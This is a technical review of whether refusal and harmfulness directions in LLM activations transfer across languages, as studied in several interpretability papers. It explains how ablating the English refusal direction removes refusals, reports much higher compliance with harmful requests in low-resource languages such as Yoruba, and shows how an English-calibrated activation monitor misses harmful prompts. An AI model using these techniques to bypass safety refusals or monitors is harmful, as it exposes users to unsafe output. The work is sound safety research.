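# Do Safety Directions Found in English Work in Other Languages?

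## How a concept direction is extracted and how its transfer is tested

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its answer from them. Researchers have found that some properties of a text show up as directions in the space of these activations. For example, true statements differ from false ones along one direction, and requests the model refuses differ from those it answers along another. Such a direction is called a concept direction. Researchers can compute one from a few hundred example prompts, then use it to monitor a model or change its behavior. Most safety-related directions come from English prompts, but people use the models in many languages.

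Models can refuse harmful requests much less often in some languages than in others. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 572 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, in English and in 13 machine translations. The model complied with 1.9% of them in English and 82.9% in Yoruba, a West African language. Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a similar pattern on *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages. It refused about 90% of prompts in English and 55% in Yoruba, though these figures are rough because there were only 14 prompts per language.

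When a model refuses a request in English but answers it in Yoruba, the refusal direction found in English may not exist for Yoruba text. It may also exist, but harmful Yoruba prompts may shift the model's activations only a short way along it. Or the prompts may shift them far enough, but the later layers may fail to turn this into a refusal. Each fault needs a different repair, and telling them apart takes more than one kind of measurement. These measurements require access to the activations, so nearly all the experiments use open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters released in 2024. Their results may not carry over to larger or newer models.

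### From activations to a direction

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Each layer computes an update from this vector and adds it back, and the running vector is called the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, the vector has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers, so a 20-token prompt produces 560 vectors, one for each token at each layer.

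The position matters because a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Chat models wrap each request in a template, which adds a few fixed tokens after the user's words to end the user's turn and open the assistant's. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has five of these post-instruction tokens. Their vectors can depend on the whole request, and because the tokens are the same for every prompt, any difference between two prompts' vectors at the same token must come from the earlier text.

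The usual way to get a direction is difference-in-means. The researcher collects a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $N$ of harmless ones, runs them all through the model, and records the activation $\mathbf{h}_{i,l}(x)$ of each prompt $x$ at token position $i$ and layer $l$. The direction is the average over one set minus the average over the other:

$$\mathbf{r}_{i,l} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x \in H} \mathbf{h}_{i,l}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} \mathbf{h}_{i,l}(x)$$

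Topics and phrasings that vary within both sets mostly cancel out. Systematic differences between the sets remain, including accidental ones. For example, if the harmful prompts are shorter or more often begin with a command, the vector will partly encode that.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) made this the standard method for extracting a refusal direction. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, Arditi and colleagues found one direction that stopped the model from refusing harmful requests when removed and made it refuse harmless ones when added. Their prompts were in English, so they did not establish what the direction does in other languages.

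The formula gives one candidate for each layer and position, so Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens, has 160. Wang and colleagues, who follow the same recipe with 128 prompts per set, remove each candidate from the activations in turn and keep the one whose removal weakens refusal most on a small validation set. Their refusal score is the log of the total probability that the model gives to typical refusal openings (such as "Sorry") as the first token of its answer, minus the log of the probability of all other tokens. They collect these openings separately for each language. They also discard candidates whose removal changes the first-token probabilities too much, because breaking the model would also weaken refusal.

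Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, instead use the layer at which a classifier best separates their English prompts. This criterion doesn't measure whether the direction affects the model's behaviour. A direction chosen for its effect on English refusals is already known to control refusal in English, so only its effect in the other languages is a finding about transfer.

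### Refusal, harmfulness and truth

Researchers can extract refusal, harmfulness and truth directions with the same subtraction. They vary the prompts and, less obviously, the token position at which they read the activations.

For a refusal direction, the harmful set should contain prompts that the model refuses. Wang and colleagues drop every harmful prompt with a negative refusal score before they take the averages. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) sorts prompts only by whether the model refused them. For a harmfulness direction, researchers sort prompts by content, so a harmful prompt stays in the set even if the model answers it. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) use this method in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, starting from an extended version of the dataset that Wang's group used.

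In English the two constructions give nearly the same direction, because the models refuse almost everything harmful and answer almost everything harmless. This makes the names unreliable. Arditi and colleagues warn that "refusal direction" is a convenient label and that the vector may represent something like harm or danger. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, use "refusal direction" for a contrast between unsafe and safe English prompts, which Aziz's group would call a harmfulness direction. In a language where the model answers most harmful requests, the two constructions can give different directions, so it matters a good deal which one a paper used.

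Harmfulness and refusal can also be separated by token position. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, report that the two concepts have distinct directions with different effects on the model. According to *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, they extract the harmfulness direction at the instruction and the refusal direction at a post-instruction token. However, a direction extracted at the end of the instruction can be confounded by the final token, which varies from prompt to prompt. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) built a harm direction at that position in 75 separately pretrained models. In 71 of them, the instruction's final token explained the scores along the direction, and the study stopped using the direction as a comparison for refusal. A translated request usually ends in a different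 token from the original, so this confound is a particular concern in multilingual work.

Extracting a truth direction requires no harmful prompts. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, contrast simple true and false statements, many of them built from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They read the activations around the end of each statement, where the model has processed the whole claim. Using the same template for true and false statements removes many of the accidental differences that can arise between harmful and harmless requests.

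### Scores, probes and interventions

With a direction in hand, a researcher can score any new prompt by projecting its activation onto the direction. Let $\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \mathbf{r}/\|\mathbf{r}\|$ be the direction scaled to length one. The score is

$$s(x) = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top \mathbf{h}(x)$$

and measures how far along the direction the prompt lies. A score alone does not sort prompts into harmful and harmless. For that one needs a threshold, and setting it is called calibration.

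AUROC, the most common measure of how well scores separate two classes, does not use a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, adding 10 to every score or halving them all does not change it, but either change can make an existing threshold useless.

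A probe does the same with learned weights. It is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, that takes the activations $\mathbf{h}$ and outputs the probability $\sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{h} + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ is perpendicular to the plane that best divides the classes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines a truth direction as the perpendicular to such a plane.

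The logistic regression vector and the difference of the means can point in different directions. Marks and Tegmark explain that if another feature overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts its weights away from that feature to reduce interference. The tilted vector may then separate the classes well without pointing along the concept. They instead use the difference of the means, $\boldsymbol{\theta}$, as the direction and score a statement by $\sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\mathbf{h})$. For data from the same source as the training set, they add a correction, $\sigma(\boldsymbol{\theta}^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{h})$, where $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary within each class. This correction improves the boundary between the classes without changing $\boldsymbol{\theta}$.

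Scoring leaves the model alone. Two other operations change its activations while it runs. Ablation removes the component along the direction:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}$$

After ablation every prompt has a score of exactly zero. Wang and colleagues apply it at all layers and all token positions, so that a later layer cannot write the component back. Addition, or steering, pushes the activations along the direction by a chosen amount $\alpha$:

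$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}$$

One layer is enough for this. Every prompt's score at that layer rises by $\alpha$, whether the prompt is harmful or not.

### Geometry, reading and causation

Researchers use three tests of transfer between languages, and often report success or failure on one test as success or failure of transfer in general.

*Geometry.* The researcher computes a direction separately in each language and compares the two vectors by their cosine similarity,

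$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}, \mathbf{r}_{\ell}) = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}^\top \mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\|\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}\|\,\|\mathbf{r}_{\ell}\|}$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposites. In a space of 3,584 dimensions two random vectors typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.4 is already far from chance. (Real activations do not spread evenly in all directions, which makes the true baseline somewhat higher.) Cosine ignores length. Oppong and colleagues therefore add a measure that takes it into account, the share of the English difference that the other language retains:

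$$\text{retained component} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}^\top \mathbf{r}_{\ell}}{\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}^\top \mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}} \times 100\%$$

In a reading test, the English direction, or a probe trained on English, scores prompts in the other language, and the result is an AUROC. Balani and Panda fit their probe to 450 English prompts and use no data from the target languages. The meaning of the AUROC depends heavily on which harmless prompts the harmful ones are compared with.

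To test for causation, the researcher ablates or adds the English direction while the model handles prompts in the other language, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that the model answers. Ablation tests whether refusals in that language depend on the direction, and addition tests whether adding the direction is enough to cause refusals.

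Testing transfer requires deciding which answers count as refusals, and this is harder in languages that few tools handle well. Wang and colleagues translate the answers back into English and pass them to WildGuard, a classifier for refusals and harmful content. Aziz and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It agreed with human labels on 92.5% of 600 audited answers, and it mislabeled other answers as refusals more often than it missed real refusals. For Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, Oppong and colleagues consider model judges too unreliable and instead compute the probability the model assigns to stock refusal phrases. However, a model that produces garbled Amharic will assign a low probability to any fixed phrase. Small differences in compliance between low-resource languages are therefore weak evidence.

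The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) divides the hypothesis into the same three versions: pairs that differ in a concept share a subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. According to the survey, Park and colleagues showed in 2024 that a suitable inner product (a way of measuring lengths and angles) can unify the three versions. The multilingual papers compute their cosines and scores with the ordinary dot product, which is not guaranteed to unify them.

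### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had only two entries, with the language on the horizontal axis and harmfulness on the vertical one. Take these averages:

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (0, 1) | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 1 and 5 |
| Second language | (6, 0) | (6, 2.5) | (0, 2.5) | 0 and 2.5 |

Both differences point straight up, so their cosine is 1, the maximum. The English direction, scaled to length one, is (0, 1), so a prompt's score is just its second entry. The gap of 6 between the languages does not affect the score.

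If the scores of individual prompts are spread evenly within 1 unit of their group's average, harmless prompts in the second language score between −1 and 1, and harmful ones score between 1.5 and 3.5. Every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one, so AUROC is 1.

But a monitor needs a threshold, and someone with only English data would set it at 3, halfway between the English averages. In the second language, the typical harmful prompt scores only 2.5, so the monitor would classify three quarters of harmful prompts as harmless. A few labelled examples from the target language can therefore help a lot, since a threshold of 1.25 would separate its harmful and harmless prompts without error. Aziz and colleagues report a milder version of this pattern in real models, where harmful prompts in low-resource languages mostly still rank above harmless ones but score lower than in English.

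The retained component here is $(4 \times 2.5)/(4 \times 4) = 62.5\%$. This reflects the second language's shorter difference (2.5 against 4) but not its lower harmless average (0 against 1). If that average had been 1, the typical harmful prompt would have scored 3.5 and cleared the English threshold, with the same 62.5% retained. A measure built from differences between averages cannot detect a shift that moves both classes by the same amount.

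The cosine and AUROC don't determine what the model will do, which also depends on how its later layers use the score. Suppose those layers produce a refusal whenever the score exceeds 3. Ablation sets every score to zero, so compliance with harmful prompts rises from 0% to 100% in English but only from 75% to 100% in the second language, even though the direction plays the same role in both. Addition looks more effective in the second language. Adding 1.75 raises the harmful prompts to between 3.25 and 5.25 and leaves the harmless ones below 3, so the model refuses all the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. In English, the same addition would raise some harmless prompts above 3, and the model would refuse those too. If the later layers didn't use the vertical axis at all, neither intervention would change the model's behavior, but the cosine and AUROC would still be perfect.

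### How the tests come apart in real models

Directions can differ considerably in angle and still have nearly the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for different kinds of non-compliance, from refusing unsafe requests to not answering requests that were too vague. In Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, the cosine between two of these directions was typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any one of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style of the refusal. ASmoderate cosine is therefore not a good reason to predict that an intervention will fail, although the paper did not study transfer between languages.

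In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct the refusal direction for Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, is almost perpendicular to the English one at layer 30, where she extracted them, with a cosine of about −0.01. Removing the English direction still raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, about four fifths of the possible increase. Noise may partly explain the low cosine. The model refuses few Bashkir prompts to begin with, so the Bashkir vector is probably a noisy estimate, which would lower the cosine even if the model relies on the same axis in both languages. The choice of layer also matters, because similarity between the two languages peaks at around layers 35 to 40.

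A direction that classifies statements well does not necessarily control the model well either. The clearest evidence comes from English truth probes. Marks and Tegmark trained a logistic regression probe and a difference-in-means probe on statements about cities, then tested both on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. The two probes were about equally accurate. But when they added each direction to false statements in Llama-2-13B, the logistic regression direction moved the model 13% of the way towards treating them as true, and the difference-in-means direction moved it 77%. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 55% and 58%, so how much the choice of method matters depends on the model. A multilingual study that reports only a probe's AUROC therefore doesn't show how well its direction controls the model.

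Probe results and cosine similarity can also disagree. In Mistral, another open model that Oppong and colleagues tested, an English probe assigned harmful Swahili prompts a fairly high probability of being unsafe, even though the Swahili direction had a slightly negative cosine with the English one (about −0.15). They attribute this to the probe picking up broad features of unsafe text that do not line up with the English direction. They did not intervene on the models, and they describe their evidence as correlational.

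An intervention can also work where reading fails. If harmful and harmless prompts in some language have the same scores, AUROC is 0.5, yet adding the English direction may still make the model refuse, because the later layers respond to the added signal regardless of its source. The model would then refuse both kinds of prompt, so a rise in refusals after addition means little without the refusal rate on harmless prompts for comparison.

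### Which languages count as low-resource

Most of these studies group languages into resource tiers (high, medium and low) by how much text is available for training. Developers seldom publish the language mix of their training data, so researchers rely on indirect measures, which give different results.

Aziz and colleagues classify a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, medium-resource if it makes up 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Balani and Panda base their classification on the training data of NLLB-200, a translation model that covers 200 languages. Ivanova uses the classes of Joshi and colleagues (2020), which run from 0 for the languages with the fewest language-technology resources to 5 for those with the most. Wang and colleagues state no criterion but name Polish, Thai and Yoruba in a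 footnote as their mid- and low-resource languages.

Polish is classified differently depending on the measure. That footnote gives it as an example of a less-resourced language, but it is high-resource by its share of Common Crawl and class 4 of 5 on the Joshi scale. Thai is medium-resource by Common Crawl and class 3. Ivanova argues that only Yoruba (class 2) is clearly low-resource among the 14 languages Wang's group tested, so the evidence that a direction transfers "regardless of resource level" includes only one language at the low end. Languages with more speakers don't always have more resources. Belarusian, with about 5 million speakers, ranks one class above Yoruba, which has 47 million.

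A language is safety-aligned for a model if the model reliably refuses harmful prompts in that language. This is also distinct from resource tier. Models tend to refuse more reliably in higher-resource languages, but there are exceptions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 25.0% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language by Common Crawl share, and 6.1% in Arabic, a medium-resource one.

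## Why languages might share a direction

A direction found in English text can work on Yoruba text only if the language model represents the relevant property, such as harm or refusal, similarly in both languages. Many researchers think that models do this in their middle layers. On this hypothesis, the early layers turn words into a representation of their meaning, the middle layers work on that meaning in a form largely independent of language, and the late layers turn the result back into words. A harm or refusal direction in the middle layers would then apply to every language the model understands.

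### Meaning in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English. It used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to give the word the model would produce if it stopped there. When Llama-2 translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the last layer gave the correct Chinese word, but intermediate layers gave "flower". On translation prompts like this, the 80-layer version gave no sensible word in its first 40 layers, favoured English in layers 41 to 70, and favoured Chinese only in the last ten.

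The logit lens doesn't show whether later layers use what it decodes. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They gave Llama-2-7B a prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian, and copied the last token's activation into a run translating "lemon" from French into Chinese. Copying at layers 0 to 11 changed nothing. At layers 12 to 16 the model answered "lemon" in Italian, and at later layers it answered "book" in Italian. The output language and the concept therefore enter the activation at different depths.

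Despite that result, each language could still have its own code for "book", with a separate translation step for every pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for one word over five input languages and patched in the average. If the codes were separate, the average should not represent the word clearly. Instead, the correct Chinese word became more likely than with an activation from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same language pair gave no such gain. Five other models also translated better from the average. However, all the concepts were simple ones such as "book", and harm is more complicated.

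*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu et al., 2024) found a similar pattern for whole sentences. Across 5,260 English–Chinese pairs, translations had more similar activations than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers.

### English or a shared code

People often sum up these findings as "the model thinks in English", which could mean two things. The model might translate its input into English, so that a Chinese sentence produces roughly the same activations as its English translation. Or it might represent meanings in a way that isn't specific to any language, but is closest to English words because English dominated training.

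Wendler and colleagues favour the shared code. In Llama-2's middle layers, most of each activation pointed in directions that have little to do with any output word. If those layers held an English word, the activations should point towards the vectors the model uses to output words. Wu and colleagues' results also fit a shared code better. In Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers were closer to Chinese words even when the input was English. In BLOOM, trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages, no language dominated the middle layers, yet translations still had similar activations.

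A code shared across languages may still depend on which languages the model learned. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models that had the same exposure to English but different second languages, eight in all. The second language changed where English concepts were represented in the activations, most strongly in the middle layers.

If the model translated everything into English, a safety direction that failed on Yoruba prompts would fail because of poor translation. If languages instead share a code, English is only the language in which a direction is easiest to estimate, and a direction extracted from Chinese prompts should work on English ones too.

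### A language offset plus a shared concept

Dumas and colleagues write the activation for a word as a concept part plus a language part. For a yes-or-no property such as harmfulness, the same idea gives a simple formula for the mean activation of prompts in language $\ell$ at one layer:

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell(c) = \mathbf{o}_\ell + c\,\beta_\ell\,\mathbf{v}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for prompts with the property and 0 for those without it. The offset $\mathbf{o}_\ell$ depends only on the language, $\mathbf{v}$ is a concept vector of length one that all languages share, and the strength $\beta_\ell$ is how far the property moves activations in that language. The two-dimensional example in the previous section follows this formula, with offsets (0, 1) and (6, 0) and strengths 4 and 2.5.

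Difference-in-means cancels the offset:

$$\mathbf{r}_\ell = \boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell(1) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_\ell(0) = \beta_\ell\,\mathbf{v}$$

This works only if both sets of prompts are in the same language. Subtracting harmless English prompts from harmful Yoruba ones would leave the difference between the two languages' offsets in the result.

There is good evidence that each language shifts a model's activations by its own offset. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) cites earlier work in which shifting activations by each language's mean made it easier to match sentences with their translations. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) measured the effect in the translation model NLLB-200, using 101 basic concepts in 135 languages. It divided the average distance between different concepts by the average distance between translations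 of the same concept. For single words, subtracting each language's own mean raised this ratio from 1.15 to 2.46, while subtracting one mean for all languages raised it only to 1.76. NLLB-200 is a favourable case, however, because it was built for translation. For general language models, *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) found that the directions separating two languages were stable for most pairs but degraded for closely related or underrepresented languages.

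The formula makes a different prediction for each of the three tests of transfer.

*Cosine.* The vectors $\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}$ and $\mathbf{r}_\ell$ are multiples of the same $\mathbf{v}$, so their cosine is 1 however weak the second language is. Real estimates contain noise. If the noise in each vector has length $\tau$ and is perpendicular to everything else, which is roughly true of random noise in thousands of dimensions, then

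$$\cos(\mathbf{r}_{\text{en}}, \mathbf{r}_\ell) \approx \frac{\beta_{\text{en}}\,\beta_\ell}{\sqrt{(\beta_{\text{en}}^2+\tau^2)(\beta_\ell^2+\tau^2)}}$$

Suppose $\tau$ is half the English strength. A language as strong as English then has a cosine of 0.8 with English, and a language a quarter as strong has a cosine of 0.4, although the concept vector is identical. A low cosine in a weak language is therefore poor evidence that the concept has a different direction there. The retained component that Oppong and colleagues report equals $\beta_\ell/\beta_{\text{en}}$ when there is no noise, so it measures strength relative to English.

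*AUROC.* Within one language the offset shifts every score equally and drops out. If individual scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in both classes,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\beta_\ell}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strength of $3\sigma$ gives 0.98, a strength of $\sigma$ gives 0.76, and zero strength gives 0.5. The offset still matters for calibration, since it moves all scores by $\mathbf{v}^\top(\mathbf{o}_\ell - \mathbf{o}_{\text{en}})$ relative to English. This shift is zero if the language directions are perpendicular to the concept. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) constructs a space with that property, so it is possible in principle, but a trained model need not have it.

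*Steering.* The effect of adding $\alpha\mathbf{v}$ doesn't depend on $\beta_\ell$, as long as the later layers respond to $\mathbf{v}$ the same way in every language. So as a language gets weaker, reading should fail before addition does.

### What would break the formula

The concept vector might rotate from one language to another. If the second language's vector lies at an angle $\theta$ to the English one, the cosine between them is $\cos\theta$ even without noise, and the English direction picks up only $\beta_\ell\cos\theta$ of the signal. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) studied an extreme case: single-language models trained on different text with no shared parameters. Their activations matched after a rotation. When the researchers inserted a rotated English activation into a German model completing a sentence about a capital city, the model usually named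 the capital from the English prompt. So an English direction can be useless in another language unless it is rotated, even if meanings are arranged the same way internally in both.

The strength might also be close to zero because the model does not detect harm in that language. The measured direction would then be mostly noise, and AUROC would be about 0.5, even if adding the English direction still produced refusals.

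Finally, the formula describes a single layer. If the signal appears at layer 20 in English but only at layer 30 in another language, a comparison at layer 20 gives the same result as a strength of zero. Distinguishing a late signal from a missing one requires measurements at many layers. The Bashkir signal may be late in this way, since its direction is perpendicular to the English one at layer 30 but closer to it some layers later.

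### Steering negation across languages

Negation is a cleaner test of the formula than refusal, because every language has it and a model's safety training does not target it. Languages also express it differently. French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, while Vietnamese and Chinese put a single particle before it. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) extracted a negation direction in each of English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, using 150 pairs of sentences per language that differed only in whether they were negated. They then added or subtracted a direction at one layer while six open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, translated new sentences. They counted a translation as a success only if it reversed the negation, kept the rest of the content and stayed in the right language.

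The English direction added negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed it in 77% to 99%, depending on the model and language. Random vectors of the same length typically added no negation, and they removed it in at most 8% of cases. In three of the models, Nguyen and colleagues also tried the English direction on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, which they had not used to choose it. It succeeded at least 85% of the time.

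The direction seems to encode more than the word "not". The models had translated 44 negated Chinese sentences with words such as "unwilling" instead of an explicit negation, and subtracting the direction reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases. At every layer where a direction worked well in its own language, it also worked well in the other three, so nothing suggests that the models process negation at different layers in different languages.

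This is strong evidence for a shared concept vector, but the setting was favourable because translation requires a model to carry meaning between languages, and all eight languages have more training text than Yoruba or Bashkir. Sharing was also uneven. In Llama-3.1-8B, the French direction removed negation from 95% of French sentences but only 43% of English ones. Part of that gap may come from the steering strength, which the researchers had tuned on French.

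### Overlapping but not identical directions

The negation directions had cosines of 0.48 to 0.82 with one another. In Gemma-3-4B, the average had initially been 0.96, but one activation dimension accounted for 85% to 93% of each direction's squared length. Setting that dimension to zero lowered the average cosine to 0.64 and changed steering success rates by at most 2 percentage points, so the original cosine had mostly reflected a dimension with almost no effect on negation.

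Other high cosines may have the same problem. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that in Gemma-3, sentiment directions from single languages have cosines of 0.982 to 0.997 with a multilingual direction. In Qwen-3, the cosine for Javanese, a low-resource language, is 0.937. Nguyen and colleagues found no comparable outlier in the Qwen models they tested, so the Javanese figure is easier to trust than the Gemma ones.

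The gap between 0.64 and 1 could come from noise or from a part of the direction that is specific to each language. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, tried to separate the two. They steered four models towards metaphor, idiom, irony or sarcasm while the models continued plain image captions in six languages. With directions taken from another language, the intended figure of speech appeared in 20.4% of outputs, up from 12.1%. They then split each language's own direction into a part along the average of the other languages' directions and a remainder. That average worked at least as well as the language's own direction in 15 of 24 combinations of model and language, and the remainder worked less well in all 24.

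The offset formula predicts this, because averaging over languages keeps $\mathbf{v}$ and cancels much of the noise. Steering with the remainder beat not steering in 52 of 88 finer comparisons, only somewhat more than chance, which is at best weak evidence that the remainder contains a useful language-specific signal. However, the shared part may not represent only metaphor or irony. The directions contrast figurative texts with image captions, so they could also encode genre. Averages built from the wrong figure of speech also raised the rate.

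The formula does not cover the Bengali results. In Qwen3-8B, directions extracted from Bengali raised the rate in other languages by 18.9 points, while directions from other languages lowered it in Bengali by 0.6 points. When Liu and colleagues directly asked the model to use a figure of speech in Bengali, it did so in only 20.8% of outputs. Its weakness may lie in writing figurative Bengali, which happens after the middle layers. If steering fails in a low-resource language, that is therefore not enough to show that the language lacks the direction.

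### Reading and steering over typological distance

If languages only partly share a code, transfer should be worse between languages with very different grammars. Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, tested this on 17 languages in XGLM-1.7B, an older multilingual model. He trained a probe on each language to detect subject–verb agreement errors, then tested it on the other 16. Across the 272 ordered pairs, accuracy fell as syntactic distance rose, with a correlation of −0.66.

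Much of this correlation may be an artefact. The probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic, four of the five most distant languages in the sample, did no better than guessing in their own languages, so they had nothing to transfer. Without them the correlation is −0.47, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to +0.18. But dropping them also narrows the range of distances, which by itself weakens a correlation. Rahbar concludes that the two effects cannot be separated in this sample.

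Offsets could also contribute, because Rahbar measured accuracy, which a shift in offset can lower. Related languages probably have similar offsets, since *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) found that the vectors distinguishing languages in Gemma-2-9B group by language family.

Steering did not follow the same pattern. Rahbar added one language's direction while the model processed text in another and measured how much the model's preference for the grammatical sentence grew, in units of log-probability. Directions from other languages increased it by 2.85 more than random directions did on average, and this advantage was positive for all 17 source languages. Its correlation with distance was only −0.22. Treating the 272 language pairs as independent gives p = 0.0006, but they aren't independent, because each language appears in 32 of them. Using the 17 languages as the units gives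 p = 0.155. A sample of 17 could easily miss a modest trend, so distance may still affect steering.

In the offset formula, only reading depends on the strength in the target language, which is one reason reading and steering might differ. The formula does not explain why a language's own direction had an effect of 6.21, more than twice that of a borrowed one. The concept vector may rotate somewhat between languages, or the method may exaggerate the differences. These directions come from logistic regression, which tilts them away from overlapping features, possibly by different amounts in each language.

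### English as the source language

English may also be a better source of directions than other languages. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to distinguish about 50,000 English sentences from copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. On grammaticality benchmarks in six other languages, the English probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 (Russian) to 0.83 (Swedish) in Gemma-2-9B, and 0.57 to 0.68 in the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B. In Llama-3.2-1B only, they also tested probes trained on one of the six languages and tested on another, which scored 0.49 to 0.60. The English probe beat the best of these for every target language except Italian, where it tied.

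Wang, Qiu and colleagues suggest that English dominates the models' internal space. But their comparison is unfair because the other probes were trained on existing benchmarks with different kinds of errors and, in some cases, far fewer sentences. Even a fair comparison might favour English when the model doesn't work in English. A model that is best at English would have a large $\beta_{\text{en}}$, so an English direction would contain relatively little noise even if the code belonged to no language. If noise is the main problem, averaging directions from several well-resourced languages, as Liu and colleagues did, might work better than using English alone.

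## Removing and adding the English refusal direction in other languages

If English is only a convenient source for the refusal direction, a direction taken from Thai or German prompts should work about as well. Wang and colleagues tested this in a NeurIPS 2025 paper that several later papers extend or dispute. They removed and added refusal directions taken from different languages while open chat models responded to harmful requests in 14 languages.

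Removing a direction tests whether it plays a causal role in refusal. If each language had its own refusal direction at right angles to the English one, removing the English direction would leave refusals in the other languages intact. If those refusals disappear, they depended on something that the English direction also captures.

### The PolyRefuse dataset

Wang and colleagues built a dataset called PolyRefuse by using Google Translate to translate English prompts that Arditi's group had used into 13 languages. The harmful requests came from three public test sets, and the harmless instructions came from Alpaca, a general dataset. Every prompt exists in every language, so differences in compliance between languages can't come from different topics.

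Translation errors can also affect the results. To check the translations, Wang and colleagues translated the harmful test prompts back into English and used SBERT, a model that compares the meanings of sentences, to score how close they were to the originals. Dutch scored 91.4 out of 100, Thai 81.6 and Yoruba 72.4. Some of the Yoruba requests that the model complied with may therefore have become harmless or unclear in translation. The scores don't show how many, because translating back into English can also introduce errors. The paper gives no scores for Japanese or Chinese.

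They extracted directions with the recipe already described, which keeps only harmful prompts that the model leans towards refusing. The validation set had 32 harmful prompts per language. They limited changes in the first token's probabilities to 0.2 in KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

The filter on harmful prompts matters most in Yoruba, where it leaves only the minority that the model tends to refuse. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B typically opens its refusals of Yoruba prompts with "I", as it does for English prompts, so even these refusals may often be in English.

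The test set has another 572 harmful prompts per language, which puts the sampling error of each compliance rate at about 4 percentage points or less. WildGuard judged the answers after translation into English. Before any intervention, the compliance rates included these:

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| German | 3.5% | 13.5% | 1.4% |
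| Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Thai | 10.0% | 21.0% | 4.5% |
| Japanese | 25.0% | 22.2% | 5.4% |
| Korean | 29.2% | 23.4% | 7.9% |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |

Wang and colleagues highlight rates above 10% but don't use that as a strict cut-off for calling a language safety-aligned. In practice, they apply the term to every language in the dataset except Yoruba, even though Qwen exceeds 10% in ten of the 14 languages, including German, Chinese and Thai.

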